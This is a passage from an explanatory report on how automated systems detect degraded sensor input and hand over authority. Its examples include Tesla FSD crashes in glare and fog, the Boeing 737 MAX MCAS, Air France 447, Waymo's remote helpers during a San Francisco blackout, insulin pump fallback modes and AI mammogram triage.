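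Ensembles of neural networks generally predicted wider ranges where their errors were larger, so they ranked the risky cases correctly. But the ranges were far too narrow overall and contained the truth only 60% of the time. A gate with a fixed threshold would have accepted too many of these predictions despite the correct ranking.

Tuning on familiar data did not help either. When Lawal and colleagues adjusted each method's settings to do better on held-out familiar cases, the adjusted version beat the original in 59% of comparisons on new familiar data but in only 49% under the hardest condition. They also found that, even when conditions do not change, calibrating on readings from the engines used to train the model, instead of on whole engines left out of training, makes the ranges too narrow, so they contain the true value 2 to 6 percentage points less often on new engines.

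### A method that declines to predict

The twelfth method could abstain, giving no range when too few calibration cases resembled the new one. It abstained 98% of the time for values outside the training range, which is the right response when the data contain no information about the case. It could do this because it measured how familiar the inputs were, separately from the model's own estimate of its error.

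On the concrete data, it still answered 3% of the hard cases, about eight per run, but its ranges contained the truth for only 67% of those. It was also overcautious with small samples. In the middle condition, where an answer was possible in principle, it abstained on up to 76% of cases in one dataset because too few calibration cases were relevant. Giving it the exact differences between the old and new data, instead of estimates, made it abstain slightly more.

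This kind of familiarity check can work only if the change is visible in the inputs. One of the seven datasets came from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian street, next to an accurate reference instrument. Lawal and colleagues trained models on the readings up to the end of November and tested them on the following winter. For every input, at least 98% of the winter readings were within the range of the earlier ones, so very little looked new. But cold weather and sensor ageing had changed how the readings related to actual pollution levels.

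From December to March, the ranges from one common method contained the true pollution level only 69% to 74% of the time, compared with at least 93% on held-out readings from before December. The abstaining method declined to answer in 68% of the winter cases and was right in about 95% of the rest, but no guarantee covered those answers. Comparing inputs cannot reveal that the same sensor reading now corresponds to a different pollution level. Detecting that change requires true values from the new conditions, which were available here only because the reference instrument was still running beside the sensor.

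## Detecting degraded sensors in vehicles and aircraft

Unlike the street sensor that Lawal and colleagues studied, a car has no reference instrument beside it to give the true position of everything on the road ahead. Engineers therefore build monitors that check perception without relying on the model's confidence. A monitor can compare one sensor with another, check that successive readings are consistent, measure how far away the car can detect objects, or test whether the input resembles the training data.

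### Comparing sensors

Suppose a camera places a lorry 80 metres ahead and a radar places it 50 metres ahead. A monitor that compares the two distances detects the problem at once, even if both sensors report high confidence. It can't tell which sensor is wrong, so the car should act on the shorter distance. With three sensors, the monitor can use the distance that at least two agree on.

The method fails when sensors err together, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. If two sensors each fail in one hour out of 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 5% of failures have a cause that disables both sensors, such as dust or a bad software update, both fail about once in 200,000 hours, or 500 times as often. A third sensor of the same kind hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too.

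A majority of sensors can also be wrong. Aircraft measure their *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing, with small vanes on the fuselage. In November 2014, two of the three vanes on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at almost the same angle during the climb, so the flight computers disregarded the third. The aircraft's stall protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control, according to German accident investigators.

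Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer causes of failure. Low sun blinds a camera but not a radar. Thick fog weakens both cameras and lidar, while radar mostly gets through. A car with eight cameras is well protected against one broken camera but poorly protected against dust, which affects all eight. However, different types of sensors disagree more often. If a car brakes because its radar registers a metal bridge as an obstacle, the driver behind may not expect it.

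### Checking consistency over time

A monitor can detect some faulty readings from a single sensor by checking whether they are physically plausible. A car travelling at 100 km/h gets 2.8 metres closer to a stationary lorry in a tenth of a second, so if the measured distance drops by 10 metres in that time, the reading is almost certainly wrong. The monitor can also flag a possible fault when a lorry that was 60 metres ahead disappears from one frame to the next.

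The check cannot detect a constant error that was present from the start, such as the one from the radar knocked two degrees to one side. It also cannot detect a lorry that the software never picked up, because there is no track to break off. Mud that builds up over an hour changes each frame too little to be noticed. A frozen sensor gives perfectly consistent readings, so a good monitor should also flag readings that stay the same while the car's speed and surroundings change.

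Fog that affects every sensor is harder to detect when it arrives gradually. A sudden loss of all tracked vehicles is easy to notice, but if they disappear one by one, the software may treat each as having left the road.

### Measuring visibility

A camera can measure fog without recognising any vehicle. The contrast between an object and its background falls with distance x as

C(x) = C₀ × e^(−kx),

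where C₀ is the contrast close up and k is larger in thicker fog. By a common definition, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, or about 3 / k. If lane markings 40 metres ahead show half the contrast of markings 20 metres ahead, k is 0.035 per metre and visibility is about 86 metres.

The result is a distance, so a car can use it to set its speed. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, do this for lidar in rain. They object that most speed limits for bad weather, like the German 50-metre rule, reflect what people can see rather than what sensors can detect. Their method uses the intensity of the rain to estimate both the lidar's range D and the road's friction μ, and then solves a more cautious version of the stopping-distance formula for the speed v:

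(v + ρa)² / (2μg) + vρ + ½ρ²a = D.

Here ρ is the response time, a is the car's maximum acceleration and g is gravitational acceleration. The formula is cautious because it assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can until it starts to brake. With ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and μ = 0.5, a range of 100 metres permits about 101 km/h and 50 metres permits 68 km/h. The method also caps the speed below the point at which the tyres would float on the water. Yu and colleagues tested it in simulation, so it is still unclear how well a real car would estimate the rain.

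Of the four kinds of monitor, this one works best in fog that affects every sensor, because it detects the fog directly. But it measures only conditions along the light's path, so it can't detect when software fails to recognise an overturned trailer in clear air. An average over the whole picture can also hide a small patch of glare covering the road. If the picture is blank white, it contains no markings to measure, and the monitor should report bad visibility rather than missing data.

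### Recognising unfamiliar input

A monitor that compares each image with the training data can detect problems that nobody planned for, such as a cracked lens or a strange colour cast. But it may miss a washed-out camera image, which can look much like an ordinary bright sky.

Developers can also weaken this kind of monitor by improving the detector. If they add thousands of foggy pictures to the training data, the detector will probably get better in fog, but the monitor will stop flagging fog because it is now familiar. The car still can't see a lorry 150 metres away, so input can be familiar and still be too poor for the action the car is about to take.

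All four monitors together can still miss a failure. For example, every camera may fail to recognise a white trailer lying on its side across a motorway at noon. Their outputs match and stay consistent from frame to frame, visibility is excellent, and the image looks like ordinary road and sky. Only a sensor that detects solid objects without having to recognise them, such as lidar, would give a conflicting reading.

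### What a second of delay costs

A monitor that checks ten frames a second and wrongly flags 1% of good frames will raise 360 false alarms an hour if it reacts to every flag. If it waits for three flagged frames in a row, and the errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm about once every 28 hours and react only 0.2 seconds later. But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. A white van that fills the picture may look like glare until it moves away, so a real monitor may have to wait much longer to be sure.

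The times below are illustrative, for a car at 130 km/h that relies on its driver to brake:

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor confirms that the view is degraded | 1 s | 36 m |
| The car decides to warn and sounds the alert | 0.5 s | 18 m |
| The driver looks up, understands and brakes | 2.5 s | 90 m |
| The car brakes to a stop at 5 m/s² | 7.2 s | 130 m |
| Total | 11.2 s | 275 m |

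If the alert sounds one second before an impact, only 36 metres are left. Even if the brakes came on immediately, the car would hit a stationary obstacle at about 110 km/h. Such an alert is almost useless for preventing accidents, although a log would record that the monitor detected the problem.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, is investigating whether a monitor of this kind works in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that a person has to supervise at all times. It opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 in response to four crashes that happened after a car using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

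One of the four killed a pedestrian in November 2023. According to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla's FSD software amid safety concerns*, a 71-year-old woman in Rimrock, Arizona, had got out of her vehicle after a rear-end collision when the Tesla struck her. The Tesla's driver, who was also struggling with the glare, has not faced charges. A supervising driver is supposed to catch the cameras' failures independently, but low sun can blind the driver and the cameras at the same time.

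NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and opened a deeper engineering analysis, EA26002, the same day. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), traces the monitor to mid-2021, when Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" for the change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The change also removed radar, the sensor that could best have detected what a blinded camera missed.

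By then the agency had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. In those it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check on consistency over time might have caught the lost tracks, but it could not have caught the vehicles that FSD never detected.

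Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The analysis does not show that the update would have prevented those three, and it implies that the other six would have happened anyway. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

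The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including the newly added 2025 and 2026 model years. NHTSA is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one, and is examining six more incidents that may be related. It has not concluded that the cars are defective. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article sharply critical of Tesla, the agency typically completes such an analysis within 18 months and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall. That would mean a decision by about September 2027.

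### What the agency wants to know

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, asks Tesla for the length of each delay in every condition where FSD hands control to the driver. Tesla must give the time from when the obstruction comes into view to when the system recognises it, from recognition to the alert and to the decision to disengage, and from the alert to the disengagement itself. It must also list any conditions that the system cannot recognise at all.

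In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. A quieter alert may make false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking away can miss a real warning.

The agency also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether this caused more missed detections. On the day it sent the request, it closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If false braking does little harm, Tesla should set the monitor to err towards false alarms, since failing to detect fog can kill. The closure doesn't settle how much harm a more sensitive monitor would do, because such a monitor would brake or warn more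 often than the cars in that inquiry did.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a camera-processing method, "direct photon-counting", that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results, and an assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash. If it gives the software raw sensor values instead of a processed picture, it could well recover detail that ordinary processing discards. It could not recover detail where light has saturated the sensor, or detail lost because fog or dust scattered the light before it reached the lens.

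NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The agency has not published the contents, so the title is suggestive but proves little.

The request also lists public statements that may lead drivers to expect too much. Tesla posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and chief executive Elon Musk answered a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight with "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The agency had raised this concern in 2025, when Tanya Topka, who runs its defects office, questioned Tesla about a function that seemed to conflict with a supervised system and cited a company statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". Drivers who believe such statements are less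 likely to notice fog that the monitor has missed.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the radar document, false braking and the details of each crash. The extension did not cover the questions about time intervals or the change from red to yellow. The memo is the latest official step in the investigation, which remains open.

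### What nine crashes can show

Nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD has driven into glare, fog or dust, so the nine crashes do not give a failure rate. They would be about one in 11,000 if it has done so 100,000 times, and about one in 1.1 million if it has done so 10 million times. Even a known crash rate would not measure how often the monitor fails to warn the driver, because nobody files a report when it misses fog on an empty road or when it warns a driver in time.

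Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. The crashes still show that the monitor can miss the problem or warn too late in conditions that most drivers meet regularly.

To calculate an error rate, the agency also needs the monitor's record on cases where nothing went wrong. It has asked for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses in Tesla's data for two components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It has also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in poor visibility, which would be a better denominator for the rate.

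The answer also matters for cars that no driver supervises. Newsday (2026) noted that the upgrade came as Musk was preparing to launch a model without a steering wheel or pedals. Nobody in such a car could take control after a late warning.

### One vane on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a different fault. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes, which were mounted on either side, on any given flight. When the angle of attack seemed too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up.

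Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. According to the final report of the US House of Representatives' transport committee (2020), that version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the tail has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, even though a single vane could trigger it.

The limit also applied to each activation rather than to the total. Pilots could stop MCAS and move the stabiliser back with switches on the control column, but MCAS acted again if the vane still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches. If a crew reversed only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be a further 2.5 degrees nose-down after five activations.

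On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its final report (2019) that a repair shop had miscalibrated the left angle-of-attack vane, which read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right vane showed about 15.

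A check on consistency over time would probably have caught the Ethiopian fault, since an airliner's angle of attack does not change by tens of degrees in under a second. It would have helped much less on the Lion Air flight, where the error was steady. Comparing the two vanes would have revealed both faults. The 737 MAX was meant to have an alert for such a disagreement, but on many aircraft it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, which the Lion Air jet lacked. Even a working alert would only have informed the pilots and would not have stopped MCAS.

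The US Federal Aviation Administration set out the changes it required in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020):

| | Original MCAS | After the 2020 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One vane | Both vanes, compared |
| If the vanes disagree | MCAS keeps acting on its one vane | MCAS is off for the rest of the flight |
| Repetition | Again, five seconds after the pilots stop trimming | Once for each high-angle event |
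| Size | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Never more than pilots can counter with the control column alone |

Boeing gives the threshold for disagreement as 5.5 degrees, and the faults on both flights were several times larger. Two vanes that freeze at the same wrong angle would still pass the comparison, as happened on the Lufthansa Airbus. If this happened on a 737 MAX, the limits on repetition and size would protect the aircraft, because they don't depend on detecting the fault. A December 2022 US law also requires the 737 MAX to get a system that calculates the angle of attack from other measurements, with deadlines that depend on when the MAX 10 is certified.

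### Better detection or less authority

Boeing could have detected the faulty vane on the 737 MAX without a new sensor or a cleverer algorithm, by having the function read both vanes before acting. Tesla's cars did have a monitor, but it is suspected of failing to recognise what was in front of the cameras. Simply comparing the cameras with each other would not fix that problem if they all face the same dust.

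Both problems fit one rough formula for the risk from a degraded sensor:

risk = P(degraded) × P(missed, if degraded) × harm from acting on the bad input.

A better monitor misses degradation less often, and a limit on authority reduces the damage when the monitor does miss it. Halving the miss rate has the same effect on the risk as halving the damage, but a reduction in damage is easier to verify. Engineers can test in a simulator or on a track how much damage a function can do when its input is wrong. To estimate how often a monitor misses dust or glare, they need many examples, including kinds they haven't thought of. Where the miss rate is unknown, as it is for Tesla's monitor, a lower speed in low sun or thin fog is therefore the safer choice, even though it will often slow the car needlessly.

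Boeing could easily combine both remedies because the 737 MAX flies safely without MCAS. European regulators tested the aircraft with MCAS switched off and found it stable. A false alarm from the vane comparison therefore does little harm, so the threshold can be strict. A car travelling at 130 km/h with blinded cameras can't just switch off its perception and keep driving.

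## What happens after authority is withdrawn

When a system loses authority, its task usually still has to be done, though this was not true of MCAS. A driver may take the wheel, a remote worker may advise the car, a medical pump may switch to a simpler program, or a doctor may read the scan. Withdrawing authority reduces harm only if the person or program that takes over does better than the original system would have.

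### A driver with a few seconds' notice

Researchers usually measure *takeover time* from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on the subject, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, although the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds, probably because test drivers are paid to watch the road.

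A minority of drivers need far longer than average to take over, so a warning that suits the average driver is too short for them. Drivers may also need longer in heavy traffic. In one experiment in the review, young drivers needed 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. Studies recommend warnings of between 5 and 15 seconds, and the 10 seconds in UN Regulation No. 157 is in the middle of that range. If a warning comes much earlier, drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

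Liang and colleagues therefore suggest adapting the warning to the driver. The car would predict the takeover time and add a buffer, which averaged six seconds in the studies they compared. To predict that time, the car would have to detect where the driver is looking and whether the driver's hands are free, and this perception can also be wrong.

Fog doesn't seem to make drivers slower to take over from an automated car, but it reduces how much of the road they can see while they do it. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, had 30 people watch videos in a simulated car that was following another at 80 km/h. Half of the 540 takeovers were in light fog, with a visibility of 140 metres. On average, drivers took 3.12 seconds to press the button for manual driving and another 3.89 seconds to use the pedals or wheel. Fog had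 no significant effect on either time. In those seven seconds the car travels 156 metres, which is further than the drivers could see in the fog.

The second step took some drivers longer only because they had no reason to act while the car in front kept a steady speed. When that car braked hard, the second step took 2.73 seconds. Even with that quicker response, a car that kept its speed until the driver acted would travel about 130 metres. If a stationary obstacle came into view 140 metres ahead, only 10 metres would be left, and the car would need about 49 metres to stop at 5 m/s².

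A quick first input is also a poor predictor of whether the driver will avoid a crash. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) had people read a text in a simulated car travelling at 110 km/h. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary one eight seconds away, while two faster cars approached in the next lane. Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 hit at least one vehicle, most often the first of the faster cars. The analysis excluded five other people, some because they lost control or never responded, so the true failure rate may be slightly higher.

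The researchers chose a situation they knew was difficult, so 44% is not an estimate for ordinary handovers. But an automatic brake could have handled the same situation easily. At 110 km/h, the car travels 244 metres in eight seconds, and braking at 5 m/s² would stop it in 93 metres, so it could have waited almost five seconds for the driver and still stopped in time. A stationary car on a fast road is a hazard to others, but this one would have stopped behind an obstacle that already blocked the lane.

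Drivers also need time to settle after taking over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) analysed 704 takeovers in a simulated town by 58 drivers who had been playing a puzzle game on a phone. Their steering took about eight seconds to become steady and their speed eight to ten, whereas warnings in the studies the paper reviewed averaged six seconds. The paper counted driving as steady once it no longer differed significantly from later driving. With more data, smaller differences would become significant, so the measured times would probably lengthen.

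A long warning may not be enough for someone who was asleep. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) had 24 drivers nap in a simulator, then gave them 30 seconds to take over. Drivers woken from deeper sleep made more driving errors afterwards, even though the takeover happened on a straight, empty road. All had been told to sleep no more than four hours the night before, so rested people might do better.

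All these experiments begin with a clear request to take over, which real cars don't always give. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drove two cars with driver assistance towards sharp curves and stationary obstacles on a test track. Neither car asked the driver to take over, though both sometimes gave other warnings. The test involved only two cars and two drivers, but its results are consistent with the late alerts in the Tesla crashes. A car that relies on its driver should therefore start to slow down when it issues the request, without waiting for the driver to respond.

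### Air France 447

Professional pilots can also fail when a machine hands them control. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising at 35,000 feet, when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the Airbus A330's computers detected inconsistent airspeed readings and disconnected the autopilot. This response was correct and prompt, but less than four and a half minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard.

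The aircraft could still fly, and it would have stayed close to its normal speed if the pilots had kept its nose angle and engine thrust roughly constant. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and *stalled*, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never identified the stall. The captain, who had been on a rest break, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected.

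The pilots took over an aircraft that had just become harder to fly. The computers no longer had reliable airspeeds, so they had also dropped the protection that normally prevents an A330 from stalling. It was night, and neither co-pilot had trained for manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeeds, while a dependable autopilot gives pilots little practice at flying without it.

The stall warning made matters worse. It relied on the angle of attack, which the computers treated as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. Rejecting doubtful data in this way had seemed safe, but it stopped the warning while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the airspeed rose and the warning started again.

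An autopilot that relies on a false airspeed can itself endanger an aircraft, so none of this means that the autopilot should have continued as before. The BEA also examined more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar Airbus aircraft lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and those crews kept control. This is only weak evidence that the fallback usually worked, because a handover that fails once in 20 attempts would still have a better than even chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

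A fallback between full automation and none would probably have been better. The aircraft's gyroscopes were working, so a simple automatic mode could have held the nose angle and thrust for a minute without relying on the blocked probes, giving the crew time to work out what was wrong. Such a mode would not suit every emergency.

### Remote helpers during a power cut

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so Waymo, the largest American operator, relies on remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a question to the remote staff. A staff member answers, and the software can accept or reject the advice.

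This works well as long as few cars need help at once. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* that many self-driving cars taking emergency measures together can cause jams or accidents, though one car doing so has little effect on traffic. San Francisco had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark.

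Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars sometimes also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

In January, Waymo (2026) reported to California's regulator that the first lights failed around noon and that its cars coped for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total includes stops for ordinary congestion, so the number that the backlog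 caused is unknown.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March. According to SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. The agency also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 cars were in the area, so this must be the number of stops.

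Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative told the regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". That is consistent with the city's account, but a few blocked ambulances can do more harm than hundreds of late passengers. At the March hearing, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

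The cars seem to have perceived the dark traffic lights well enough. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. Although each request was cautious, together they did more damage than the uncertainty they were meant to resolve.

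### Why rare requests can overwhelm the staff

A queue calculation shows how this can happen, though it requires an assumption about how often cars request help. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies for that figure in February 2026, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes one minute. On average, the cars send 25 requests a minute and keep 25 of the 70 staff busy. If the requests are independent, the number of busy staff typically varies by about √25 = 5 either way, so all 70 will almost never be busy at once. A manager might well conclude from these figures that there are too many staff.

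Now suppose a power cut affects 800 of the cars, and each of them needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. If they never had to wait, they would send 160 requests a minute. The other 2,200 cars send about 18 a minute, which leaves 52 staff for the 800. Each staff member answers one request a minute, so they need 800 / 52 = 15.4 minutes to answer all 800 cars once. Each car therefore drives for five minutes and then stands still for about ten. At any moment, about 540 of the 800 are stationary.

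| | Ordinary day | Power cut | Power cut, a quarter of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute if no car had to wait | 25 | 178 | 58 |
| Staff on duty | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Affected cars standing still | almost none | about 540 of 800 | about 40 of 800 |

The real outage was milder than this, with about two long stops per car over 11 hours. But the calculation shows why a fallback needs enough staff for the largest number of cars that a single event can affect, even when the average rate of deferral is low. To avoid the queue in this example, the company would need at least 178 people, about 150 of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Cutting the affected cars' requests to a quarter would also prevent the queue and would cost much less.

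The order in which staff answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer in order of arrival, they may clear a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting for an answer. Smith suspects that handling such queues poorly can cause spiralling delays, worse than the staff shortage would cause by itself.

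A remote fallback can also fail because the original fault disables it. The power cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's facilities also lost power, so it began recalling cars to its depots at about 3 pm. The company blames the delays on the number of requests and does not mention lost connections. Still, an earthquake could easily stop the cars and cut them off from their remote helpers at the same time.

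Waymo has since changed its software and procedures. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. At the March hearing, a Waymo manager said that cars notified of a regional outage no longer need to contact remote staff when they reach them (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

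The change gives the cars more authority during an outage than they had before. That is sensible if staff nearly always told the cars to go, because asking them added delay and hardly any safety. But if staff often told the cars to wait, the change removes a useful check when junctions are chaotic. Regulators would need to know how often staff told the cars to wait in order to judge the change, and Waymo's filing does not include that figure.

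A remedy for dark traffic lights also doesn't help with other events that stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

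Where the car waits is a separate problem. A car can wait ten minutes for an answer without blocking anyone if it pulls over before sending its question, but not if it sends the question from the middle of a junction. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a mitigated risk condition needs a minimum standard. Smith also says that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

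### Insulin pumps that return to manual mode

A simpler program can take over without a queue. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they have to take it. Too much can make them unconscious within hours, while too little usually harms them more slowly. In a *hybrid closed-loop* system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes and a pump adjusts the background flow of insulin. The user still has to enter meals.

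The first such system on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which American regulators approved in 2016. If its sensor readings stopped or looked doubtful, the pump switched to a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes and usually asked for a finger-prick blood test. If the problem persisted, the pump returned to manual mode and delivered insulin at rates the user and doctor had set in advance. It also left automatic mode when glucose stayed very high for too long.

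The insulin pump's manual mode has several advantages as a fallback. It doesn't depend on the doubtful sensor, it is always available, and it is similar to how most users had managed their diabetes for years. But the pump switched to it so often that many people stopped using the automatic mode.

In the trial that supported approval, the 124 participants had automatic mode on a median of 87% of the time (Bergenstal et al., 2016). Berget and colleagues (2020) found lower everyday use among 92 children and young adults, who used automatic mode 66% of the time in the first month and 51% in the sixth. By then, their pumps were in fallback mode almost half the time.

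In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal and colleagues (2019) followed 79 patients at one clinic. After a year, 26 had stopped using automatic mode, and 16 of those gave sensor problems as the reason. A study of single exits from automatic mode would miss the burden of a safety check that wakes people at night for a blood test. Each exit may be safer than continuing on a doubtful reading, but repeated exits can leave users worse off by leading them to give up automatic control for good.

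Newer devices leave automatic mode less often. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G can stay on its fixed, cautious rate for up to four hours instead of 90 minutes, and it can stay in automatic mode through longer periods at its highest and lowest delivery rates. Its later sensors also need no routine finger-prick calibration. Tandem's Control-IQ, a rival system, returns to the user's preset rates after about 20 minutes without sensor readings, and it resumes automatic control when the readings return, without any action by the user.

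Da Silva and colleagues (2022) found that 4,120 users of the 780G were in automatic mode 94% of the time. Their glucose was too low 2.5% of the time, within the usual target of less than 4%, so the more permissive rules had not obviously made the pump dangerous. In a six-month trial of Control-IQ, Brown and colleagues (2019) reported that users spent a median of 90% of the time in automatic mode.

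These figures are not a fair comparison with the 670G. Medtronic employees took part in the 780G analysis. It covered people who uploaded their data, who may be more committed than the average user. Adults also tend to use these systems more consistently than teenagers. Better sensors and looser rules arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Still, the difference between 51% and 94% is large, and the reasons Lal's patients gave suggest the device caused much of it.

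Suppose a user's glucose is in the healthy range 75% of the time in automatic mode and 60% of the time in manual mode (both figures are invented). Overall, it would be in range 68% of the time if automatic mode were on 51% of the time, and 74% if automatic mode were on 94% of the time. To get the same gain with automatic mode on only 51% of the time, the designers would have had to raise the time in range in that mode by about 13 percentage points, which would probably have been much harder.

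The fallback also becomes less reliable the more time the pump spends in automatic mode. The preset manual rates are correct only if someone keeps them up to date, and a user who hasn't needed them for a year may have gained weight or started to exercise. If the sensor then became unreliable, the pump would switch to outdated rates. Doctors can guard against this by reviewing the manual settings at every visit, much as airlines can make pilots practise flying by hand.

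### Doctors who read the uncertain scans

Deferring to a human is easier in medical screening than in driving, because a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) can wait until tomorrow and an expert is usually available. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although they find cancer in only about six women in 1,000. If software could settle the clear cases, radiologists could concentrate on the others.

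Leibig and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this on German screening records. Their software decided the mammograms it was confident about, whether normal or suspicious, and passed the rest to a radiologist. These are the results on data from screening sites that had not contributed to its training:

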